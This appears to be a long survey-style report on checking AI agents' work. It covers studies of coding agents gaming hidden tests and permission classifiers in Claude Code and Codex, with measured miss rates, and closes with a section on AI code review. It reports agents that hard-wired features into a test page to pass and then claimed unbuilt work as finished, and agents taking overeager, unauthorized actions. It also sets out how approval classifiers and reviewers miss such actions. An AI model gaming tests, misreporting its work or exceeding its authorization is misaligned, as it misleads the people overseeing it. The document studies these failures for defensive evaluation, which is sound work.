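A correct rule can still cover only part of a request. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table with rows that users can select and sort. The original used React, a toolkit for web pages, and the agents had to rebuild it in Angular, a different toolkit, as a library that other programmers could reuse. Both agents were versions of GitHub Copilot, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5.

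The agents received the complete working original, so they did not have to guess how the table should behave. The 222 hidden tests compared the new table's behavior with the original's. In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them and see which passed, but could not read their code.

When the agents had no access to the tests, their work passed between 148 and 189 of them. When they had access, their work passed 221 or 222 in 11 of the 12 runs. In the remaining run, the agent never ran the tests, and its work passed 161.

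The tests couldn't operate a library by itself, so they ran on a small demonstration page that was supposed to use it. Ma and colleagues examined where each agent had put the code for four features: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around by keyboard. In 7 of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the agent had written at least one of these features directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. One run produced only a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent's closing message included sorting, selection and resizing in its list of finished work.

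To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled features in the libraries and reran the tests. Two runs had perfect scores, including 29 out of 29 on resizing. When they disabled the resizing code in one library, the score stayed at 29 because the demonstration page had its own copy of that code. Disabling the resizing code in the other library made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The tests were sound, since the original passed all 222 and a correct library would have too. But they checked only behavior, while the request also asked for reusable code. Even when told that the tests were a development aid and not the goal, the GPT-5.5 agent bypassed its library in two of three runs. The Claude agent did so only under looser instructions, also in two of three runs.

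Hiding the tests from the agents would be a poor remedy. Agents that couldn't see the tests wrote genuine libraries, but each library lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviors. Four of the Claude runs with access to the tests got a perfect score and produced a library that the page really used for all four features. A better remedy is to add a second mechanical rule that the tests must fail when the library is disabled. But someone has to think of that rule, and no one could tell from the perfect scores that it was needed.

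With 18 runs on one task, the study establishes that this can happen with current agents but not how often it does.

### Models that write the rules

Writing a rule for every part of a request takes time, so a team might have a model write the rules. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this arrangement with 48 invented tasks about access permissions, payments and suppliers. In each task, one agent read a request that contained two mandatory requirements, several preferences and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. That agent passed instructions to two others, which proposed settings, and a fourth agent combined their proposals into a decision.

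The first agent also copied out each requirement word for word and translated it into a formula, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. A program confirmed that the quoted words appeared in the request and signed the list cryptographically. After the agents decided, the program checked their decision against every formula. A language model received the same list and decision and gave its own verdict, which the system recorded but did not use. The code and the model could therefore be compared on identical cases.

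The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In runs where a tool's output misrepresented a requirement, 61 of the agents' first decisions broke at least one original requirement. The program missed 13 of them (21%) and the model missed 25 (41%). The true difference is plausibly between 7 and 34 percentage points. The program also raised far fewer false alarms, though that comparison included only 28 good decisions.

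The program evaluated every formula correctly, so it missed bad decisions only when a formula did not match the request. When the researchers supplied correct formulas, it missed none. This result was nearly guaranteed because the correct requirements were written in the same notation as the formulas, but it does show that the remaining errors came from translating requests into formulas.

We calculated the residual risk for each arrangement from the published percentages for runs without any interference. The systems with a check could try once to repair a rejected decision.

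| Who checked the decision | Good decisions approved | Bad decisions approved | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 21 of 48 tasks | 27 of 48 tasks | 56% |
| The model | 17 of 48 tasks | 9 of 48 tasks | 35% |
| The program, with the signed list | 21 of 48 tasks | 7 of 48 tasks | 25% |

The program cut the risk by more than half. The number of good decisions didn't change, so the reduction came mostly from blocking bad ones.

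The benefit disappeared with better generators. When gpt-oss-20b played the agents, only 1 of 36 unchecked decisions was bad. Adding the signed list raised this to 4, and good decisions fell from 35 to 23, partly because the model often failed to produce a usable list. With gemma-4-12b, bad decisions rose from 3 to 6. These counts are too small to establish that the check did harm, but harm is plausible because the agents rarely broke a requirement, while the translation was still often wrong and the program enforced the wrong version.

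If a model writes the rules for a mechanical check, its errors become wrong rules. Replacing the model's verdict with code therefore helps only if the model translates requests into rules more reliably than it judges results.

A signature shows that nobody has changed the list since the program signed it, but not that the list matches the request, so it doesn't help with translation errors. In further tests, someone tampered with the request before the agent wrote the list, and every bad decision that got through was based on a corrupted list with a valid signature.

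Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested small models rather than flagship ones, on tasks with only three settings. Stronger models might translate such short requests almost perfectly. They also chose requirements that fit into formulas, and they note that many real requirements don't.

### Asking models which rules code can check

Someone has to decide whether a formula could settle a question before writing one. A formula can check "Send the disclosure within three business days" using only two dates, but checking "Disclose material conflicts of interest" requires a judgment about what is material.

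Rhodes tested whether four models could distinguish conditions that code can check from those that need judgment, using 73 single conditions split from the longer rules of one deployed credit agent. A model over-claimed when it labeled a condition as checkable by code but the condition needed judgment. This is the more dangerous error, because the system then skips the judgment and nobody learns that it was needed.

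According to the agent's own grading instructions, 24 of the 73 rules needed judgment. GPT-4o over-claimed on 71% of these, Claude Sonnet on 62%, Llama 3.1 70B on 46% and Claude Opus on 29%. Rhodes later added a newer reasoning model, which over-claimed on 92%.

The same models behaved differently on 231 rules taken from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the US. GPT-4o over-claimed on only 1% of the rules in this set that needed judgment. A team that tested it only on legal texts would have considered it the most cautious of the four models, and would not have expected it to over-claim far more often on the credit agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that rules for agents look mechanical because they mention database fields, as the rule about customer consent does.

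Each percentage is very uncertain because there are only 24 rules. The 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 85% for GPT-4o and 15% to 49% for Claude Opus. The labels are also a problem, because the grading instructions marked 20 of the 24 rules as needing both code and judgment, and Rhodes counted these as judgment. Only four rules needed judgment alone. GPT-4o got three of them wrong and Claude Opus got one wrong. The evidence for a shift towards over-claiming is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

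Asking several models helped somewhat. All four agreed that code could check 41 of the rules, and they were wrong on 7 of those (17%). Sending all 73 rules to code would have been wrong for 33% of them. On the legal texts, where the models tended toward different verdicts, unanimous verdicts were wrong only 3% of the time.

Rhodes then tested the checks instead of asking models about them. A model wrote a check for each rule, and a program accepted the check only if it read fields that the agent can't write, its result changed when those fields changed, and it gave nearly the same results when the records were reworded. This procedure rejected five of the seven rules that the unanimous models had wrongly sent to code. Overall, it accepted 20 rules and was wrong about 3 of them (15%).

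That is hardly better than the 17% from simply asking, and the procedure covers half as many rules. Rhodes acknowledges that it missed its target. A check can pass every test while covering only part of its rule, as happened with a rule that contained three obligations. The tests also used only 36 invented records.

An alternative was to accept a check if its verdicts agreed with those of a model judge. For rules from the AI Act, agreement with the judge did not show whether code could settle them. The judge can make the same mistakes as the models that labeled the rules, and a check that copies the judge repeats those mistakes.

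### A valid proof of the wrong statement

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) sorts verification methods into levels by how trustworthy the source of the verifier's standard is, and calls that source the anchor. At level 0, a model declares its own work correct. Level 1 uses fixed rules taken from the task's text, and level 2 uses an independent record of the truth, such as a known answer or the result of running a program. Another model's opinion doesn't count as independent.

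A level 2 method has difficulty detecting omissions. For example, substituting a number into an equation shows whether that number is a solution, but not whether there are others. Levels 3 and 4 use formal systems that can also establish completeness, level 3 for a single property and level 4 for a whole field. Level 5 would do this for any property, which Yin argues is impossible.

One system can combine checks at very different levels. A proof checker is at level 4 because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. But if a model translated the original question into the formal statement, the only evidence that the translation is correct is the model's own claim, which puts that step at level 0. In one of Yin's case studies, a verifier passed all 42 of its unit tests but received the wrong problems from the model it was supposed to check. The levels describe the most a method can guarantee,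 not its measured error rate.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how people can settle the statement themselves. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified "both the statement and the proof". According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, they certified that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly, the files compile, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. A proof of some easier statement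 could have passed the checks for compilation and validity.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent comparison tools confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem was identical to Mathlib's definition. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could therefore have made the task easier by rewording the hypothesis.

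Lean's documentation for a tool called Comparator describes such a comparison. A trusted file contains the theorem with its proof left blank, and a second file contains the submitted proof. The user also lists which axioms (statements accepted without proof) the submission may use. Without this list, a careless or dishonest author could assume the conclusion, because Lean lets authors add axioms, even false ones. The Riemann proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

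The communities also ran several separately written proof checkers to guard against faults in Lean itself. Two of these have formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so hidden code in the original files couldn't interfere.

The certified theorems extend to the generalized hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not to the wider families for which mathematicians expect similar results. The certification also does not explain why the proof works, which Alpöge and others are still trying to understand.

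Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, and its formal version is short enough for experts to inspect. But most requests to a coding agent have no formal version. If a model writes one, someone still has to compare it with the request, or translation errors like those Chen, Zhu and colleagues found can go unnoticed.

### Dividing the work

These audits support using fixed rules for whatever can be stated exactly and a model for the rest. Coding tools already split up how they approve actions in a similar way, using lists of permitted commands and sandboxes for routine cases.

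In the receipt job, a static checker could confirm that every direct call passes a language, and a script could confirm that a test runs each call. A verifier with access to the repository would then judge what those rules don't cover, such as whether each call passes the customer's own language and whether the program sends receipts in some other way. A trained detector of false success belongs with the verifier rather than the fixed rules, because it relies on statistical patterns and isn't guaranteed to catch any particular fault.

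A model can also suggest rules, as long as someone checks them against the request. For high-stakes decisions, Chen, Zhu and colleagues recommend that the user confirm the list of requirements before the program signs it. This is much less work than reviewing everything the agents do, but the user has to notice missing requirements as well as wrong ones.

The team then needs evidence beyond a model's opinion that it has divided the work correctly. Xin, Rhodes, and Ma and colleagues all obtained such evidence by making a change whose effect they could predict and checking whether the verdict changed as predicted. A developer could do the same with a finished version of the receipt job. Undoing one of the twelve updates should make the static checker report a failure. Replacing the customer's language with "English" in one call should pass the static checker, but the model should object. If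 the model approves that version too, the team has found a fault that neither check catches and can write a test for it.

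## Measurements from systems that approve an agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode divides the work in this way, and both Anthropic and outside researchers have measured how often it errs.

### How auto mode decides

Fixed rules settle most actions. The agent may always read files and search code, since neither changes anything, and it may edit most files in the project folder. Users can add their own rules, for example to let the agent run a code formatter without asking. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a rule permitting some shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules permitted any Python program. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because a Python program can do almost anything, and the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the model.

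The remaining actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier. The model first acts as a fast filter, answering only yes or no, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking". Actions that pass the filter run. If the filter flags an action, the model reads the same material again, reasons in writing and gives the final verdict.

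Anthropic removes both the agent's explanations and the output of the agent's commands from the classifier's input. It removes the output because files and web pages can contain text meant to mislead a model. Without that output, the classifier can't tell, for example, whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that name in a list or made it up.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Including the explanations and outputs made it worse at catching actions that went too far. When given only the commands, without the user's messages, it caught the most of these actions but also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

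When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode asks the user, which limits how often the agent can try variants of the same action. In March 2026, auto mode ended unattended runs at this limit because there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, these runs now continue, but the blocked action still doesn't execute.

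### What the second stage gains and loses

On March 25, 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary sessions. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
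|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. These rates imply that it released about 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed and about 11% of the overeager ones.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions reaching the classifier are overeager. On average, the filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 overeager ones. With both stages, auto mode would block about 40 and miss 1.7. The second stage therefore avoids roughly 800 false alarms for each additional miss. A team whose agents can reach a production database might prefer the false alarms to the extra miss, but frequent interruptions lead people to turn the checks off.

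The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate, because nine misses in 52 cases give a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has few such cases because an agent must attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone must notice. In each of the 52 cases, an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to catch.

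### Consent that doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it identified a command as a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for it. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as permission.

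Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence". The user's words look like consent but don't cover everything the action would do. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

Verifiers in Peng and colleagues' test made a similar mistake when they accepted evidence for part of a requirement as proof of the whole. Hu's verifiers approved risky requests because a note said they were authorized, and checking the note's source could have exposed that claim. Checking the source doesn't help the classifier, because the user did write the words. It has to compare what the user permitted with what the command would do.

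According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is too vague because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

The classifier also receives more information than it did in March. When a command could discard unsaved code changes, for instance, Claude Code first checks whether any exist and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic tested such additions with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that supplied synthetic attacks. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. The classifier's default model has also changed since March, so the 17% figure comes from an earlier system.

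Claude Code may also drop a user's restriction, such as "don't push" written early in a long session, when it shortens the conversation, much as the summaries in Hu's study dropped the word "unverified". Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

### Requests with an unclear target

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests where the user's aim was clear but the exact target often wasn't. The requests asked an agent to cancel computing jobs, delete stored files, remove old code branches or restart services. In one, the user wrote "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and the system also contained similarly named jobs that the agent had to leave alone.

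Each request came with a fixed list of permitted targets. Claude Opus compared the agent's 253 changes with these lists. A person checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 44. The residual risks in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Base rate | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 89 of 111 | 115 of 142 | 56% | 56% |
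| Actions the classifier reviewed | 47 of 69 | 64 of 91 | 57% | 58% |

Across all four tasks, auto mode approved 80% of the good actions and 81% of the bad ones. It blocked about a fifth of all actions, but its approvals didn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. The results varied by task, and approvals did carry some information for job cancellations, where auto mode approved 89% of the good actions and 53% of the bad ones.

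Of the 115 bad actions that got through, 51 were direct edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them. The test kept such lists in the project folder, but many real systems keep them elsewhere, so this problem may be less common in practice.

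The other 64 reached the classifier. Recognizing them would often have required knowing who owned a job or a branch, and Anthropic withholds the command output that could have shown this. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier relied on how broad a command looked. It was more likely to stop a batch deletion than the deletion of one wrong branch.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% false acceptance rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A team whose agents work among other people's jobs and files should expect a rate above 17%, though probably not as high as 81%.

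The agent in this test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had named as auto mode's classifier a few days earlier. If auto mode still used that model, this was self-verification. The test doesn't show whether a different classifier would have done better.

### How people compare

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, and arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how carefully people review.

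Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands.

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The published totals give the full comparison.

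| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers blocked only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so a person who clicks through prompts as they did adds almost nothing as a second check.

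Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who got through that many prompts may also have been less careful from the start.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so some may have approved commands that they would refuse on their own computers. Anthropic was also studying its own product. These problems could account for part of the margin, but the margin is so large that they probably don't reverse the result.

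The experiment measured only false acceptances, so a system that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode's 0.4% false rejection rate from March suggests it doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from different actions and an earlier version.

Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. If they resemble the testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands, their approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them. Plans may also need changes more often than single commands do.

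Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily than other harmless sessions, auto mode will look safer even if it prevented no harm.

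### What a 99% approval rate can hide

In OpenAI's Auto-review, a reviewing agent judges requests by the coding agent, Codex, to act outside the sandbox. According to the feature's documentation page, *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent typically sees the output of earlier commands and Codex's messages to the user, both of which auto mode removes. It does not see Codex's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information but rarely does.

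In April 2026, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning effort. Trębacz and colleagues reported that it approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample from OpenAI's own work and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and asked for review of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

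These counts alone don't show whether the reviewer made good decisions. Each row of the table is an invented case that would produce seven denials on average.

| Invented case | Harmful requests | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests denied | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of requests are harmful, and the reviewer denies 90.3% of those | 7.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 1% of requests are harmful, and the reviewer denies requests at random | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1.0% |
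| No requests are harmful | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0% |

The reviewers in the top and middle rows both approve 99% of requests, but the top one removes 90% of the risk, while the middle one approves requests without real scrutiny.

The low number of denials is reassuring if the reviewer denies 90.3% of harmful requests, because seven denials would then imply at most about eight harmful requests among the 720. But the 90.3% comes from synthetic cases. If the reviewer caught only 30% of real harmful requests, the same seven denials could mean that about 23 requests were harmful and 16 of them were approved, a residual risk of 2.3%.

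The 99.1% is also limited because Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had already approved, so it shows how often the reviewer agrees with users. If OpenAI's staff approve prompts as readily as the testers in Anthropic's study did, they may have approved some requests that they should have denied.

A high rate of denials does not prove good judgment. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a denial, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of a denial even if every action is harmless.

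To estimate what fraction of approved actions are harmful, a team can have someone carefully examine a random sample of them. If none of 300 is harmful, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 actions, again with none harmful.

Reports of actual damage show what goes wrong, but not how often. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. This mostly happened in full access mode, with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. That is consistent with these protections helping, but we can't tell how much they help without knowing how many sessions ran in each mode.

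### Changing only the reviewing model

Trębacz and colleagues write that, in their evaluations, more powerful models were better at both recognizing risk and judging what the user intended, but they don't publish the comparison.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two reviewing models on the same tasks. In each task, the user asks an agent to run one of the project's tools, for example to copy a website to a test folder. In 102 dangerous tasks, the tool also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. Each of these has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

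A reviewer can't tell from the command alone which version the agent is about to run. Wu and colleagues therefore built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container before a reviewing model decides whether to approve it. The model receives a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves, and otherwise undoes them and gives the agent the reason.

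The stronger model in the table is gpt-5.6-luna. Without any reviewer, 73 of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm.

| Reviewing model | What it received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Conversation and command | 18 of 102 | 63 of 102 |
| Weaker | Conversation and command | 26 of 102 | 55 of 102 |
| Stronger | The same, plus observed effects | 8 of 102 | 1 of 102 |
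| Weaker | The same, plus observed effects | 34 of 102 | 5 of 102 |

When the models saw only the conversation and the command, the difference in harm between them was small enough to be due to chance. Both prevented harm partly by blocking many commands, including more than half of the safe twins.

With the report of effects, the weaker model allowed harm in about four times as many tasks as the stronger one, a difference too large to be due to chance. The report made the weaker model much more likely to approve safe commands but did not reduce the harm. Giving a weak verifier better evidence may therefore reduce interruptions without improving safety.

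These aren't exactly false acceptance rates, because they measure harm from the whole system and so also depend on what the agent does after an action is blocked. Wu and colleagues also ran each task only once per arrangement.

In a less resource-intensive variant, a model read the tool's code where it could and predicted the effects. With these predictions, only 4 dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the stronger reviewer still blocked 63 of the safe twins. The predictions left it uncertain whether harmless tools were safe, whereas the observed effects showed that they were.

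Better evidence also greatly reduced harm when the model stayed the same. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with gpt-5.6-luna in place of Anthropic's default classifier. This setup blocked the command in 4 of the 102 dangerous tasks and 4 of the 102 safe twins, and 64 dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced auto mode's check with Caper but kept the same agent and reviewing model, 7 dangerous tasks ended in harm.

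The tasks favor Caper because all of the harm is hidden inside tools. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks by other researchers, the same replacement reduced harm only from 14.8% to 10.0%. An agent with no reviewer had a harm rate of 19.7%, but it ran outside Claude Code, so auto mode's check may not explain the whole difference between 19.7% and 14.8%.

Caper can undo changes inside its container, but not effects elsewhere, so Wu and colleagues disabled network access during the trial run. A verifier of emails or payments has to judge the action before it happens, without seeing its real effects.

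## Observations of AI code review in use

Language models also review finished code before it is added to a shared project. A developer or agent proposes a change as a pull request, reviewers comment on it, and a person or program then merges it.

### How much of the reviewing models do

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey.

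Of the respondents, 82% said developers review most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

About three quarters of respondents said that a person always or usually checks what an AI review tool flags. These checks catch false alarms but can't catch faults the tool didn't flag. Only 22% said their organizations track the defects that reach production, so most would struggle to estimate their AI reviewer's false acceptance rate.

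*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one software company's records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

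The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People still reviewed more pull requests than before, because the total number had tripled. The share on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, and they approved about half without comment throughout. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, but it can also be a reflex, like many of the approvals in Anthropic's study of single commands.

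This company paid for AI tools without limits and pushed its engineers to use them, so it is probably ahead of most others.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a public GitHub dataset received no visible review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found much more human review in a sample limited to regular contributors. A person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such a trace.

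### A reviewer tuned to stay quiet

By October 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as internal ones. Trębacz and colleagues tuned it for precision, the share of its comments that are correct, and accepted somewhat lower recall, the share of real faults it finds. They argue that a reviewer that raises too many false alarms gives no protection because developers bypass it.

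They want each comment to be worth more than it costs the person who reads it:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If missing the fault would waste an hour later, the comment is worth posting when it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If missing the fault would waste only 20 minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. A reviewer that follows this rule and is 60% sure of a 20-minute fault will not comment on it.

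The rule is sensible for deciding which comments to post, but someone who treats the absence of comments as approval also needs to know how many faults the reviewer missed or left out. The table compares two hypothetical reviewers that each judge 1,000 changes, 200 of them faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes with a comment | Sound changes with a comment | Commented changes that are faulty | Uncommented changes that are faulty |
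|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for precision | 80 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 83% | 13% |
| Tuned for recall | 160 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 40% | 7% |

Developers would much prefer the first reviewer, because five out of six of its comments point to a real fault. But when it makes no comment, the risk of a fault falls only from 20% to 13%. Silence from a reviewer tuned to comment sparingly is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. For training models, they recommend a separate checker that catches as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

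A team can sometimes improve precision and recall together. Giving GPT-5 access to the whole repository and letting it run code improved both, and training the model specifically for code review helped further.

The deployed reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors change the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. The figures don't show how many of the 64% without comments contain a fault.

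Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so reviewing Codex's code is self-verification. Trębacz and colleagues watch for shared weaknesses by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues in Codex's code and in people's code, and they report that it remains similarly effective on both. They acknowledge that the two kinds of code may differ. If Codex made twice as many mistakes as people and the reviewer caught half as large a share of them, it would raise useful issues equally often in both.

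In a controlled test, Trębacz and colleagues had a newer reviewer look for faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and varied how much computation it could use. With little computation, it still caught many of the serious faults, but as computation decreased, its recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. A team that limits its reviewer's computation may therefore see the largest drop in recall on the code that its agents write.

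The test probably overstates recall because it includes only faults that people have already identified. Faults that every reviewer missed would lower actual recall, but the test doesn't count them.

### Anthropic's layers and its falling revert rate

At Anthropic, a lack of review comments can be enough for a code change to be merged. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the review process for Claude Code, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the diff in a fresh context. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and there is a separate security review. Mechanical checks, such as tests on several platforms, also have to pass.

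According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the same account, the reviewer posts a finding only if enough agents agree on it. Each posted finding blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or gives a reason for dismissing it.

A classifier also rates the risk of each change. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation or additions that the team can switch off, need no human approval. Ordinary product changes need one person's approval and the riskiest code needs two. A second classifier can still flag a change for human review when the first one didn't.

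Like the second stage of auto mode, the vote can only remove findings, so it cannot catch a fault that no agent reported. Only models and mechanical checks review low-risk changes before they merge, and a model also decides which changes are low-risk. In July 2026, Willison reported that the team still reviewed critical changes by hand and increasingly relied on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product.

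From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have grown. For example, if merges rose from 1,000 to 2,000 and the revert rate fell from 5% to 3%, reverts would have risen from 50 to 60.

The lower share is a good sign for the process as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the verifier's effect. The models that write the code may have improved over the same months, or the added changes may have been simpler. Anthropic's employees try new features before the public does, and the team can switch off a faulty feature without reverting its code. Anthropic published the figures in mid-October, which gave changes merged in September only a few weeks to cause problems.

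Reverts miss incomplete work in particular. If the shop in the receipt example discovered the four calls that had not been updated, its developer would probably update them and keep the eight good updates. The revert rate would stay at zero even though the reviewer had approved incomplete work.

He et al. found that, at the company they studied, the share of pull requests that revert earlier work fell slightly even as human review became thinner. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the growing number of pull requests dilutes the share, and that many defects, outages and maintainability problems never lead to a revert.

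A team can learn more about the reviewer by testing it on code that stays the same. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), one developer's commentary on Anthropic's process, Anthropic's team turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score goes up. These tests can show whether the reviewer has become better at catching known kinds of fault, but they can't cover faults that nobody has noticed yet.

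The review process has also run for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that one reviewer focused mostly on code that predated the change. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. This limit saves effort and gives an agent fewer chances to produce a version whose remaining faults the reviewer can't detect.

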